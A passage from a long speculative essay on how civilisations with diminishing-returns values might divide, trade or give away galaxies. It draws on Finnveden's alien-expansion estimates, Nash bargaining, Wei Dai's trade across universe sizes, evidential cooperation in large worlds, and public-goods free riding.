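Even nearer recipients can be reached only for a limited time. Olson points out that the expansion of the universe will eventually put NGC 300 out of reach, although it is the nearest large galaxy outside our own group and only about six million light years away. He also shows that every delay reduces a civilisation's range by the distance light could have travelled in that time. A civilisation that spent a billion years deciding whom to help would lose about a sixth of the volume it could have affected.

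Sending resources to a distant civilisation also uses up some of them. By Finnveden's figures, a probe that leaves at 80% of light speed slows to 56%, relative to the galaxies around it, after ten billion years. It can stop at galaxies on the way to gather energy and speed up again, but then no one else can use the energy it spends there.

A civilisation can leave galaxies unclaimed for another that it would eventually have met, and then it doesn't have to ship resources there. But the giver can't choose who takes the galaxies. The intended recipient or a third civilisation may arrive first, or the galaxies may stay empty while their stars burn out.

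### How much would others take?

Finnveden estimates how often each of these things would happen. He starts from two facts. No aliens have reached the Milky Way, which suggests that expanding civilisations are rare. But humanity exists, and some theories treat this as a reason to act as though life is common.

He illustrates the argument with round numbers. The observable universe contains about 10²² stars. If a civilisation arises once in every 10¹⁰ stars, there should be a trillion civilisations, and at least one would almost certainly have settled the Milky Way by now. If one arises in every 10²⁰ stars, there should be about a hundred, and it would not be very surprising that none had arrived. If one arises in every 10³⁰, humanity is probably alone.

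Silence rules out the first possibility but doesn't decide between the other two. In a very large universe, however, if civilisations arise once in 10²⁰ stars, there are ten billion times as many copies of humanity as there would be if they arose once in 10³⁰. Someone who accepts evidential decision theory, the kind of reasoning behind ECL, and adds up value across all the copies will give ten billion times as much weight to the higher rate. The self-indication assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence for worlds with more observers like oneself, leads to the same decisions.

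The full model replaces the round numbers with estimates of when Earth-like planets form and how fast civilisations spread. Finnveden calculates that about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ planets could have produced a civilisation that would have reached the Milky Way by now. Since none did, such civilisations must be rare. After he weights by copies, the median estimate is about one per 2.6 × 10¹⁶ planets. He then simulates how civilisations settle a region of roughly 400 billion galaxies, represented by 100,000 points. They spread at 80% of light speed, and the first to reach a galaxy keeps it.

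On average, humanity gets 5% of the space it could reach. If it never left home, others would eventually take 64% of that space, leaving 36% empty. Varying the timing of planets and civilisations, among other things, changed the 64% figure to between 49% and 81%. Finnveden told a reader that he would put the true figure somewhere between 30% and 95%.

A more recent series of posts, introduced by *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), puts the figure at 84% or more. It uses Finnveden's 64% as its conservative estimate. Its best guess relies on Tristan Cook's simulations in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, which combine earlier work on expanding civilisations with several theories about what observers should infer from their own existence. That guess comes from measuring the area under a curve in one of Cook's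 published graphs, not from rerunning the simulations.

Both estimates depend heavily on the weighting by copies. Causal decision theory counts only what an agent's own choice brings about. According to the series, the estimates for someone who accepts this theory and doesn't make the self-indication assumption are at most 1% with Finnveden's distribution and 50% with Cook's, and probably lower. The 84% is therefore a figure that a certain kind of agent should use when making decisions, not a measurement of how crowded the universe is.

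The series argues that someone who is unsure which decision theory is right should still use a figure close to 84%, because the evidential theory multiplies the stakes by an enormous number of copies, though it acknowledges that this step isn't fully rigorous. The argument is least convincing for agents with diminishing-returns values. Finnveden notes that his analysis assumes no diminishing returns to resources, and an agent with a low bound on value would not let a huge number of copies outweigh everything else.

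Others doubt the estimates for different reasons. In a comment quoted in the series, Ord says he thinks it more likely that humanity is alone in the affectable universe. One reader of Finnveden's post broadly accepted the reasoning but doubted the precision, and thought that much of the expected value might still lie in scenarios where humanity and aliens hardly overlap. The series itself notes that stars would burn fuel before a later civilisation reached them, which might lower the 84% to about 79%. But it also notes that Earth will stay habitable for another one to two billion years, so if humanity died out, a new species might evolve here and settle the same galaxies.

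### What an unclaimed galaxy costs

Finnveden also gives a simple formula for the value of claiming space. If a galaxy is worth v in human hands and a in alien hands, and aliens would otherwise take it with probability q, then claiming it adds v − qa. Leaving it forgoes this value, which the next table shows as a percentage of v. The middle rows are illustrations, and the 18% figure comes from Finnveden's guess at the average overlap of values.

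| Value in alien hands | q = 1% | q = 64% | q = 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in human hands | 99% | 36% | 16% |
| Half as much | 99.5% | 68% | 58% |
| 18% as much | 99.8% | 88% | 85% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| As bad as human use is good | 101% | 164% | 184% |

With linear values, leaving a galaxy is worthwhile only if a is larger than v and q is high enough. With diminishing returns, v falls as the agent's own holdings grow, so the agent should stop claiming galaxies when the next one would add less to its own aims than q times what it would add in other hands.

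If only a fraction q of what the giver leaves reaches the recipient, the best amount to leave becomes (kR − z/q)/(1 + k). The earlier giver has 100 galaxies and k = 0.1, and the recipient has one galaxy. At q = 84% the giver leaves 8.0 galaxies, and 6.7 reach the recipient. At 64% it leaves 7.7, and 4.9 arrive. Below 10% it leaves nothing, because too little would arrive to justify giving up even the first galaxy. An agent that uses the causal estimate of 1% should therefore claim every galaxy, while one with the same values that uses the evidential estimates should leave some.

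An unclaimed galaxy goes to whoever gets there first, which is likely to be a large, fast-expanding civilisation. This will usually not be the civilisation the giver wants to help, although this calculation assumes it is. In Finnveden's simulation, humanity's 5% would be about 500 million galaxies if ten billion are within reach. A giver with that many galaxies, logarithmic values and k = 0.01 should give nothing to a civilisation that already has five million, and most expanding neighbours would have far more than that.

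Restraint wastes few galaxies in a crowded universe, but it also does less good there, because most of the civilisations that took the galaxies would already be rich. A poor civilisation would benefit greatly from extra galaxies, but in a nearly empty universe there may be no such civilisation close enough to take them. Restraint helps most when a poor civilisation lies close to the unclaimed galaxies and no larger one can reach them first.

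### Does alien life make humanity's future matter less?

If other civilisations would settle the same galaxies anyway, humanity's survival may seem to matter less to the universe's total welfare. Maxwell Tabarrok, whom *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes, develops this argument from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys humanity's whole future. Tabarrok replies that if aliens would create a similar future, the second war is worse mainly because of the extra people it kills.

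MacAskill suggested that one could reasonably think there is a 90% chance that, if humanity went extinct, aliens would settle the systems we would have settled, and expect their civilisation to be about as valuable as ours. If aliens did settle them, preventing human extinction would change how those resources are used, not whether anyone uses them.

The strength of this argument depends on q and a in Finnveden's formula. If q is 64% and aliens use galaxies as well as humans would, preventing extinction is worth 36% as much as it would be if alien use had no value. Even at q = 90%, a tenth of humanity's potential would still be at stake. One reader of Tabarrok's essay pointed out that what humanity could create in its own solar system before meeting anyone might far exceed what it creates in a year now. So for someone who values resources linearly, the difference between Parfit's two wars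 would still be very large.

There is little evidence about how well aliens would use a galaxy. The series suggests that their civilisations might be about as valuable as ours, partly because only certain kinds of species may be able to settle space, and partly because nobody knows enough to predict a difference. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz expect human descendants to do better by our standards, since our considered preferences probably depend on human culture and biology. Brian Tomasik thinks humans may be more compassionate than a random species, but notes that minds modelled on human ones might suffer in more ways that we recognise as suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni points out that humanity is the only civilisation we can observe, and that its record includes both growing concern for outsiders and factory farming.

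Another critic of the series argues that people have some influence over what their descendants do and none over what aliens do. This gives an agent good reason to expect more from its own galaxies, provided its influence lasts. But the argument concerns how well resources are used, and an agent with diminishing returns might accept it and still let a poorer civilisation have a galaxy.

### Would advanced civilisations want whole galaxies?

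All these models assume that at least some civilisations expand as far as they can. Daniel Vallstrom questions this in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*. He conjectures that returns diminish so quickly that old societies have no incentive to settle whole galaxies, which would explain why astronomers see no sign of such societies.

Vallstrom uses a stricter definition of diminishing returns than economists do. A function qualifies only if it eventually grows more slowly than every root of x, so a logarithm qualifies but a square root doesn't. He chose this definition because raising a logarithm to any fixed power never makes further resources worthwhile, whereas squaring a square root restores constant returns. He also argues that evolution favours cooperation, especially among the wealthy. Such weak returns wouldn't give a cooperative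 society a good enough reason to transform a galaxy.

But weak returns can still add up to a large gain. If value follows log₂(1 + x), where x is the number of stars, one star is worth 1 and a galaxy of 100 billion stars is worth about 37. Settlement might also take few resources. Vallstrom himself estimates that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of light speed could cover the Milky Way in about 500,000 years. A bounded function such as 10x/(x + 9) would fit his conjecture better.

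The conjecture also has to hold for almost every civilisation, since a single one with linear aims could fill a galaxy. Vallstrom answers that civilisations all evolved under the same pressure to cooperate. His evidence that wealth makes people more cooperative is mixed, though. He cites a study in which wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did, but also experiments in which people offered a stranger a smaller fraction of larger sums.

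If he is right, many civilisations hold few galaxies because they don't want more. With a logarithm, the gift formula would overestimate their need because it equates small holdings with great need. A giver would have to distinguish a civilisation that is content with one star from one that is trapped there. Vallstrom suggests that an old society would probably help another that asked, if helping took few resources, but that it would not try to intervene everywhere. Waiting for a request would avoid wasted gifts, but it would exclude civilisations too young to ask or too far away to be heard in time.

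### Claiming first and sharing later

Carl Shulman argues that an agent that cares about welfare can compete with one that cares only about growth, which would remove one possible reason for restraint. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. He argues that the Eudaimonians can expand just as fast at first and create the happy lives afterwards.

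The Eudaimonians' probes need a few extra instructions about what to do once they finish spreading. Error-correcting codes would keep these instructions from changing as the probes copied themselves. Shulman guesses that carrying them might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. In an infinite space that lag would eventually leave them with almost nothing, but the expansion of the universe ends the competition long before then, so the two civilisations would end up with roughly equal shares.

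A reader replied that this takes great foresight and self-control, though he conceded that patience is easier to program into a probe than to find in a person. Another worried that the Eudaimonians might have to use all their resources for defence. The plan fails if captured systems are hard to defend.

The plan would also suit a giver with diminishing returns. By claiming galaxies first, the giver keeps rich neighbours from taking them and can hold them for civilisations that would benefit more. It would need to leave promising planets undisturbed, since settling them might prevent the civilisations it hoped to help from ever arising. It would also have to decide who should get what before launching its first probes, and send the rules for sharing with them, because most of its colonies would be too far apart to consult one another by the time expansion ended.

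## Trade and cooperation between civilisations with differently shaped values

A civilisation that cares nothing for others may still let them have most of a region of space, because it wants something from them or fears losing everything in a fight. Diminishing returns affect the terms it will accept. They also matter for the stranger idea that a civilisation has reason to benefit others it will never meet, because how it chooses is evidence of how they choose.

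### Dividing unclaimed galaxies

Suppose two civilisations reach an unclaimed region of R galaxies at the same time. If they can't agree on a division, they fight and both get nothing. The Nash solution, described earlier, picks the division that maximises the product of their gains. If the first civilisation values x galaxies at x^a, with a between 0 and 1, and the second values the rest linearly, the product is

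x^a·(R − x)

One more galaxy for the first civilisation raises its value by a proportion of a/x and lowers the second's by a proportion of 1/(R − x). The product is highest when these are equal, which gives

x = R·a/(1 + a)

If the first civilisation's value function is a square root, then a = ½, so it gets one third of the resources and the other civilisation gets two thirds. The next table applies the same rule to other value functions, assuming that the second civilisation's values are linear and that there are 20 billion galaxies to divide. All the entries are illustrative.

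| First civilisation's values | Galaxies it gets | Share it leaves to the linear one |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 billion | 50% |
| Power of 0.9 | 9.5 billion | 53% |
| Square root | 6.7 billion | 67% |
| Logarithmic, log₂(1 + x) | 920 million | 95% |
| Capped, 10x/(x + 9) | 420,000 | 99.998% |

The civilisation with capped values gives up almost everything but is still within 0.01% of its limit. It concedes so much because it would lose nearly all the value it could ever have in a fight, while another galaxy would add almost nothing. The Nash solution depends only on how each side ranks gambles, so the outcome is the same whether a civilisation's curve flattens because extra galaxies are worth less to it or because it dislikes risk. The cautious agent described earlier, which never gives anything away, would also settle for a third.

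These shares depend on what happens if the talks fail. If each side could secure 25 galaxies out of 100 without an agreement, the square-root civilisation would get 48 instead of 33. The shares also depend on the number of bargainers. A square-root civilisation bargaining with 99 linear ones gets about 0.5% of the total, and each of the others gets about 1%.

The timing of a bargain can matter as much. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers people who have steeply diminishing returns on some goods and linear returns on others. If they bargain while they are poor, they might get most of what they want from the first kind of good. Once they are rich, they have only the linear part of their values left to satisfy, so they bargain like linear agents.

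### Selling risky galaxies

Civilisations can also trade when each already has its own claims. Suppose one has a 50% chance of getting 100 galaxies and a 50% chance of getting none, for example because aliens could have settled them first. If it values a number of galaxies at the square root of that number, it would accept 25 for certain in exchange for the gamble, as in the earlier coin-toss example. A linear civilisation values the same gamble at 50 galaxies, so both gain if it buys the gamble for any price between 25 and 50. A civilisation with the logarithmic function in the table would accept as few as 9, and one with the capped function fewer than 8.

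Forethought expects people with sublinear preferences to trade away most of their resources to people with linear ones, partly because they would be less willing than people with linear preferences to exchange guaranteed resources near Earth for a larger but uncertain amount further away.

Location can lead to the same outcome, as in the earlier division of nearby and distant resources. In Forethought's version, a majority that wants a common-sense utopia takes the Milky Way, and a minority of total utilitarians takes every other galaxy. If each group began with half of everything, the majority would trade about ten billion galaxies for the other half of the Milky Way.

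The price of a risky galaxy depends on competition among buyers. If several linear civilisations bid for a square-root civilisation's 50% chance of 100 galaxies, they could push the price close to 50 galaxies, and the seller would lose almost nothing on average. The discount also depends on whether the risks are correlated. If each of the 100 galaxies had its own independent coin toss, the square-root civilisation would expect about 50 and wouldn't sell for less than about 49.9. It would accept a much lower price only if it might lose everything at once, for example because it doesn't know whether expanding aliens exist at all.

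Even at fair odds, civilisations with linear values end up with nearly everything when their gambles pay off. Forethought's prediction is therefore most plausible for the largest and most uncertain resources, and less plausible for galaxies whose risks average out.

### What the seller would have shared

If sublinear agents sell their surplus, they may have little left to give to distant civilisations. How much this matters depends on what they would otherwise have done with the surplus.

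Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting 20 billion galaxies and gives a distant civilisation's benefit a weight of k = 0.01 relative to its own aims. If both values grow with the square root of the galaxies used, the agent would give away 0.01% of whatever it got. It would sell the gamble for as few as five billion guaranteed galaxies. At that price, its expected gift would fall from one million galaxies to 500,000.

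The other agent values its own aims as the natural logarithm of 1 + x, but its concern for others is linear. It keeps 99 galaxies and gives away the rest, so its total value rises almost linearly with its resources. It wouldn't sell the gamble for less than ten billion galaxies minus about 180. So a trading partner can get resources for little in return from agents that would have shared only a small fraction, but not from those that would have given away almost everything.

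The recipients could gain or lose from such a sale. A linear buyer that wants more happy lives anywhere might help them far more than the seller would have, but one that wants copies of itself will give them nothing. The seller can also ask for something other than galaxies. Forethought points out that a minority who care about the welfare of digital beings could offer an indifferent majority something in return for treating those beings well, if good treatment takes few resources. Similarly, a civilisation that has sold its distant claims could ask the buyer to leave room for a younger neighbour.

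Two linear civilisations usually have less to gain from each other. They could make something both value, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But Forethought calculates that if they hold equal resources, even a product nearly ideal for both would only double what each gets. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems at once. Similar values don't necessarily help. In Forethought's example, two people who worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

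Concern for others can also make a civilisation easier to exploit. If one civilisation hates suffering and another is indifferent to it, the second could threaten to cause suffering unless the first hands over its galaxies. This threat would not work on a civilisation that did not care about suffering. The first civilisation might lose most of what it has by giving in. If it refuses and the second carries out its threat, the result may be worse than if the two had never met.

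### Trading influence between small and large universes

In 2014 Wei Dai described a trade that depends on the size of the universe. Tom is a total utilitarian who barely discounts the future, and Eve is an egoist who discounts it heavily. Neither knows whether the universe can support only about 10¹²⁰ computational operations or a vastly larger number, and each possibility has probability one half. They agree that if the universe is small, Tom will give Eve his entire wealth of $1 million, and if it is large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Tom accepts these terms because a dollar might do so much more good in the large universe.

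Most people are uncertain about morality and give some weight to both Tom's values and Eve's. Bostrom and Ord proposed that such a person could imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Dai noticed that the delegates would make deals like Tom and Eve's. Those who want as many good lives as possible would give up their votes in small universes for votes in large ones. Our universe now looks small, so perhaps a total utilitarian should behave as if they had already traded away their influence here.

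A deal of this kind appeals to almost any pair of linear and sublinear agents. Suppose there are equal chances of a universe with 100 galaxies and one with a million, and each agent owns half of whichever exists. A sublinear agent that values x galaxies at log₂(1 + x) would give up as many as 247,000 galaxies in the large universe to get the other 50 in the small one. A linear agent would accept anything above 50. In the earlier trades, the sublinear agent gave up risky galaxies for certain ones, whereas here it gives up galaxies in the universe where it has many to get more in the one where it has few.

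Dai had doubts about the argument. He found its conclusion counterintuitive and noticed he still cared about resources in this universe. The argument also relies on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its situation. Dai thought the theory might be wrong and that nobody knew how to apply its mathematics to humans. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* he repeats the argument but allows that a total utilitarian may reject it.

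Another difficulty is that nobody ever made the deal. Someone in a large universe would also have to keep the other half of the deal by working almost entirely for the very long term, and one reader of Dai's argument doubted that humans could.

If the argument works, it weakens the case, based on linear values, for claiming every galaxy within reach. However, it doesn't show that anyone should share those galaxies, because it lets whichever part of the agent cares least about scale decide, and in Dai's example that part is egoistic.

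### Cooperating without contact

In all these trades, each side can affect what the other gets, or at least could have made a deal with it. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an idea Caspar Oesterheld introduced in 2017, requires no contact.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two civilisations are permanently out of each other's reach and make decisions in exactly the same way. Each has a spare galaxy. It can use the galaxy for its own aims, which is worth 1 to it, or make something the other values, which is worth 3 to the other. Whatever the other does, each gets 1 more by serving its own aims. But because they decide in the same way, they will make the same choice, so they get 3 each if both help and only 1 each if neither does.

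Causal decision theory recommends keeping the galaxy, because helping won't cause the other civilisation to help. Evidential decision theory recommends helping, because it ranks options by how well things are likely to go if the agent chooses them, and a civilisation that helps can infer that its counterpart is helping too.

The civilisations don't have to be exact copies. If one civilisation's decision to help raises the probability that the other helps by c, helping is worth 3c and keeping the galaxy is worth 1, so helping is better if c is above one third.

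In a very large universe, enormous numbers of civilisations may face the choice of whether to help others with different values. Even if an agent's decision to help raises the probability that each of them helps by only 0.001, it is evidence that about a thousand more in every million will help. A decision to be selfish is also evidence about what others will do, including those that share the agent's values. The case for helping therefore depends on how strongly the agent's choice is correlated with the choices of civilisations that have different values, compared with the choices of civilisations that share its values.

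Civilisations can also cooperate without helping each other directly. Suppose there are three civilisations, and the first can benefit only the second, the second only the third, and the third only the first. If all three reason alike, each can expect to receive help when it gives help, even though it can't help the civilisation that helps it. Under evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), a civilisation therefore gives some weight to the values of others that reason this way, and serves those values whenever it can do so efficiently enough. Since it can't send them anything, it has to make what they value in its own galaxies.

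### How much ECL adds to existing concern

Finnveden calculates how much weight ECL adds. A civilisation again chooses between benefiting its own values by x units and benefiting a random civilisation's values by 1 unit. Without ECL, the second option is worth f, the average overlap in values, which he guesses is roughly 18%. Let v(i) be the overlap with civilisation i.

Now let c(i) be the probability that civilisation i makes the matching choice because the first one does. If the first civilisation favours its own values, the others that follow it favour theirs, and the total is worth

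x·Σ c(i)·v(i)

If it helps a random civilisation, those that follow it do the same, and each act of help is worth f on average. The total is then

f·Σ c(i)

Setting these totals equal gives the weight on a random civilisation's values, which is f·Σ c(i)/Σ c(i)·v(i). Dividing by f gives the multiplier, the factor by which ECL raises that weight:

Σ c(i)/Σ c(i)·v(i) = 1 + Σ c(i)·(1 − v(i))/Σ c(i)·v(i)

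Finnveden simplifies this by defining two averages. The first, a, is the average correlation with other civilisations, weighted by how much their values overlap with one's own. The second, b, is the same average weighted by how much their values differ, 1 − v(i). With N civilisations, the sum in the denominator is a·N·f and the one in the numerator is b·N·(1 − f), so

multiplier = 1 + (b/a)·(1 − f)/f

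Finnveden says he is fairly clueless about b/a but guesses one third. With f = 0.18, the multiplier is 1 + ⅓ × 0.82/0.18, or about 2.5, which raises the weight on a random civilisation's values from 18% to about 45%. He suspects that after more thought he would settle on a multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

Multiplying by f again gives the weight itself:

f + (b/a)·(1 − f)

The next table shows how both numbers change with the initial concern. All the entries are illustrations except the multiplier at f = 18% and b/a = ⅓.

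| Initial weight f | Multiplier if b/a = ⅓ | Weight with ECL | Multiplier if b/a = 1/10 | Weight with ECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34 | 34% | 10.9 | 11% |
| 5% | 7.3 | 37% | 2.9 | 15% |
| 18% | 2.5 | 45% | 1.5 | 26% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 67% | 1.1 | 55% |
| 90% | 1.04 | 93% | 1.01 | 91% |

If a civilisation already gives others' values 90% of the weight it gives its own, ECL can add very little. If it gives them 1%, about the most Soares's pessimistic guess allows, ECL could make it care dozens of times as much. These weights vary much less after ECL than before it, so two civilisations that disagree strongly about how much aliens matter could act in fairly similar ways if both accept ECL.

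If the ratio b/a is zero, ECL adds nothing, and if it is 1, a civilisation should give every other civilisation's values the same weight as its own. Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, considers an argument for a high ratio. The case for ECL is much the same whatever an agent's values are, so an agent's decision should be about equally strong evidence about everyone who considers that case. But a decision may mostly be evidence about agents that are especially similar to the one deciding, and those may well share its values. He thinks the ratio is at least a tenth for humans with different values.

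Finnveden is more doubtful about civilisations run by AI systems whose values differ from their makers'. These systems' minds are probably less like human minds, so he expects that including such civilisations would at most double the importance of helping distant civilisations.

At the larger weight, a civilisation loses less by leaving a galaxy to aliens. If aliens would otherwise settle the galaxy with a probability of 64%, the value of claiming it is 71% of its full value at a weight of 45%, compared with 88% at 18%. A civilisation with linear returns should still claim it. For one with logarithmic returns, the 27 percentage points that ECL adds would alone justify giving aliens a share of about 21%, if they act as an ordinary concern weight. Unlike overlap alone, ECL provides a clear reason to hand over a galaxy, because it supports helping others get what they value even when the helper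 doesn't value it.

### Where diminishing returns change the result

Finnveden's formula treats ten units of benefit as worth ten times as much as one. This may fail if many civilisations act at once, as ECL requires. Suppose an agent values the square root of the total good in the universe, and widespread cooperation would raise that total from 1 to 100. The agent's value would rise from 1 to 10, a gain of 9, but a straight line with the curve's initial slope would predict a gain of 49.5. The linear estimate can be wrong in this way even if the agent's own galaxies are too few to move the total noticeably along the curve.

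The error doesn't affect every decision. An agent that cares only about this total and knows what will happen should choose whichever option makes the total larger, whatever the shape of the curve. But if cooperating means giving up private aims worth 20, the straight line makes cooperation look worthwhile when it isn't.

Diminishing returns can also make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose two civilisations in separate regions each have 100 galaxies, and each can use half of them for the other's aims. The illustration below shows how much value each gets if both make the same choice.

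| What the civilisation values | Both keep everything | Both give half |
|---|---|---|
| Linear total across both regions | 100 | 100 |
| Square root of the total across both regions | 10 | 10 |
| Square root in each region, added together | 10 | 14.1 |
| Square root in its own region only | 10 | 7.1 |

The third kind of civilisation might want its art to survive in as many separate places as possible. It gains 41%, because the first galaxies devoted to its art in the other region add more than the last ones at home. With 100 such civilisations instead of two, each could devote one galaxy to each set of values and get ten times as much value as it would alone. Each would then give 99% of its resources to other civilisations' aims without caring about their welfare.

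This assumes that everyone makes the same choice. If the other civilisation makes the same choice only with probability c, each should maximise √x + c·√y, where x is what it keeps and y is what it gives. This gives the earlier formula for the size of the share, with the correlation c in place of the concern weight k. At c = 0.1, a civilisation gives about 1% of its resources to a single partner, or about half in total if it has 99 partners.

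In the last row of the table, the civilisation loses by cooperating because its values are purely local. Nothing that happens in the other region could benefit it, so ECL gives it no reason to help. The same is true of an agent that values only the difference its own civilisation makes, since it doesn't count what distant civilisations do as part of that difference.

Uncertainty about the number of partners also affects sublinear agents differently from linear ones. A linear agent is indifferent between certain help from one partner and a one-in-a-million chance that a million partners each give the same amount of help. An agent that values the square root of the help it receives values the second option a thousandth as much as the first. An agent that values help as log₂(1 + x), where x is the total help and one partner's help equals 1, values the second option about 0.002% as much.

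Supporters of ECL sometimes argue that an agent should act as though a large population of partners exists, even if that is unlikely, because the agent's choice matters most if they do exist. A linear agent can find this persuasive, but an agent whose value soon levels off has little reason to. The two agents differ less if the second agent's values are universe-wide and a large background population certainly exists, because its values are then almost linear.

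### Objections to ECL

Many people reject the first step because they hold that a choice matters only through what it causes. Our choice doesn't affect what a distant civilisation does, so giving up a galaxy to learn good news about it seems like a mistake. Defenders reply that a civilisation that reasons causally in the dilemma with an exact copy can predict that it will get a payoff of 1 when it could have had 3. Someone who thinks rationality should lead to good results will find this reply persuasive. A causal theorist will answer that the civilisation could never have made its copy cooperate.

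Evidential decision theory also seems to lead to bad choices in some cases. Suppose a hidden condition causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Susan would enjoy smoking. Since smokers are more likely to have the condition, the theory seems to imply that she shouldn't smoke, although abstaining can't protect her. The usual defence is that Susan already knows about her desire, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the condition.

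This defence protects the theory but may weaken the case for ECL. If a civilisation has already observed that it is inclined to cooperate, its final choice may give it little further evidence about others. The remaining correlation must come from the reasoning that leads to the choice. That correlation is strongest between near-copies, which are also the most likely to share values.

A civilisation could also lose its reason to cooperate by studying others, even though it needs to study them to find out what they value. Finnveden notes that people who use evidential decision theory can influence only what they haven't yet learned. Once a civilisation has seen what a neighbour chose, its own decision is no longer evidence about that choice. Some supporters suggest that agents should commit early, or follow the policy they would have chosen before they learned anything, but this relies on the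 same updateless reasoning that Dai doubted.

Real civilisations also face more varied choices than "keep" or "help". One might be deciding how to use a star and another whether to fight a war, and it isn't obvious that these decisions are correlated. Supporters answer that both face the more abstract decision of whether to take the values of other cooperators into account from now on. Finnveden makes a similar assumption in his formula and calls it a bit shaky. If few civilisations describe their choices this way, each has fewer partners, but the argument can still apply to those that do.

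Very weak correlations with distant civilisations can still matter if they are independent, because an agent with a tiny chance of influencing each of a trillion civilisations will almost certainly influence many of them. If the correlations all depend on a single uncertain fact, such as whether evidential decision theory is right, the agent influences either a great many civilisations or none, and diminishing returns again make that gamble less attractive.

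A civilisation needs some idea of what distant civilisations value before it can benefit them. It could guess that others who think about ECL care more about things that can exist anywhere, such as happiness or the absence of suffering, than about local customs. Finnveden suggests that concern about suffering may be much more widespread than any particular vision of a good future. If ten times as many agents share one's view of suffering as share one's view of a good future, but their choices are only half as strongly correlated with one's own, ECL multiplies the value of work against suffering by five relative to work towards that future. A civilisation might then benefit others mainly by preventing suffering in its own galaxies, which requires knowing much less about what they value.

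### Universes that specialise

A proposal published in April 2026 extends this kind of cooperation to universes with different physical laws. Each universe would produce whatever it makes best compared with the others, for anyone anywhere who values it. An advanced civilisation would simulate other universes to learn what their inhabitants want and whether they cooperate. Its help could then depend on theirs, which makes this closer to trade than to simple ECL.

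Suppose two universes each have 100 galaxies. In the first, a galaxy can produce one widget or ten diamonds, and in the second it can produce ten widgets or one diamond. The inhabitants of the first universe want widgets, and those of the second want diamonds. Alone, each group can make 100 units of what it wants. If each makes what the other wants, both get 1,000. The inhabitants of the first universe then use all their galaxies to make diamonds for the second group, but they are ten times better off if their values are linear.

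The proposal starts from an agent with linear values, at least above some low threshold. It also allows for some preferences that don't grow much with scale, such as a wish for one whole small universe to be used in a particular way. Universes that are bad at producing anything in bulk might be used to satisfy those preferences. But there is nothing to trade if values turn out to be the same everywhere.

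Readers questioned whether anyone could know that these other universes exist. One reader argued that societies willing to give up their own output for unseen partners would become rare, because less generous societies would outcompete them. A civilisation that controls its whole region has less to fear from competitors, but it still has to be confident that its partners are real and will do their part.

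Suppose the inhabitants of the first universe think there is a 50% chance that the second universe will match whatever share they give. If it doesn't, they get only the widgets they make themselves. Linear civilisations should still give away all 100 galaxies, since each one given returns five widgets on average. Civilisations with square-root values should give 89, those with log₂(1 + x) values about 45, and those with the capped function about 18. If the values of both sides flatten quickly, each side will keep using most of its universe to produce what it makes badly.

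## When many civilisations could help the same recipients

If several rich civilisations care about a poor one, its welfare is a shared good. Each values it no matter who pays, so each would rather another paid. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that he would benefit equally from the relief of poverty "whether I or someone else pays". He thought public pressure could get people to contribute in a small community, but less easily in a large, impersonal one.

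Suppose ten civilisations have 100 galaxies each, with logarithmic values and k = 0.1, and a poor neighbour has one galaxy. Any of the ten would give the neighbour 8.2 galaxies if it were the only giver, as in the earlier example. If all ten can give and each decides separately, each gives about 0.9 galaxies, and the neighbour receives 8.9 in total. With a thousand givers, the neighbour would still receive slightly less than 9, because each giver stops once the neighbour has a tenth of what the giver keeps, whoever supplied it.

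If the ten agree to give equal amounts, each galaxy that one of them gives brings nine more from the others. Each then gives 9 galaxies, and the neighbour gets 90. All ten prefer this to deciding separately. But each would do better still by giving nothing while the other nine kept to the agreement, which economists call free riding.

When wealth is unequal, the richest may provide all the help. If one of the ten had 1,000 galaxies and all decided separately, it would give about 90 galaxies and the other nine would give nothing. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that if people give only because they value the shared good, the fraction who contribute falls towards zero as the economy grows. Andreoni thought this conflicted with even the broadest facts about charity, and concluded that people must have other motives too. Warm glow could be one of them.

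Moving wealth between givers may make no difference to the recipient. According to *On the private provision of public goods*, a small redistribution among people who already contribute leaves their total contribution unchanged. In the example with equal wealth, if one civilisation hands half a galaxy to another, the first gives the poor neighbour half a galaxy less and the second gives it half a galaxy more.

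A civilisation that governs itself well can still face this problem with its neighbours. The essay *moral public goods* gives a hypothetical example in which people in rich countries care equally about themselves, their own country and the world. Each country acting alone might send 10% of its redistribution abroad, although everyone would prefer a joint commitment to send 50%. One reader objected that governments seemed to coordinate on pollution and arms control but not on aid, then conceded having overlooked the World Bank and the United Nations aid target. Nobody enforces that target, and most donors miss it. They may be free riding, or they may care less than the target implies.

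### One holder or many

Forethought modelled the problem in February 2026. The agents in its model are people in one society, who could set up a government to tax themselves. Applying the model to civilisations is an extension, and civilisations may not share a government.

In the version with diminishing returns, N holders divide total resources B equally. Each spends x on its own aims, and together they spend g on the shared good. Each holder's value is

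x^a + k·g^b

where a and b are between 0 and 1. This looks like the sum for a single giver, but g includes what everyone else contributes. Forethought compares three cases.

- **One holder of everything.** The last unit must be worth the same in both uses, so a·(B − g)^(a − 1) = k·b·g^(b − 1).
- **Many holders, uncoordinated.** Each has only an Nth of the resources, so its own aims are further from satisfied and another unit spent on them adds more. This multiplies the left-hand side by N^(1 − a).
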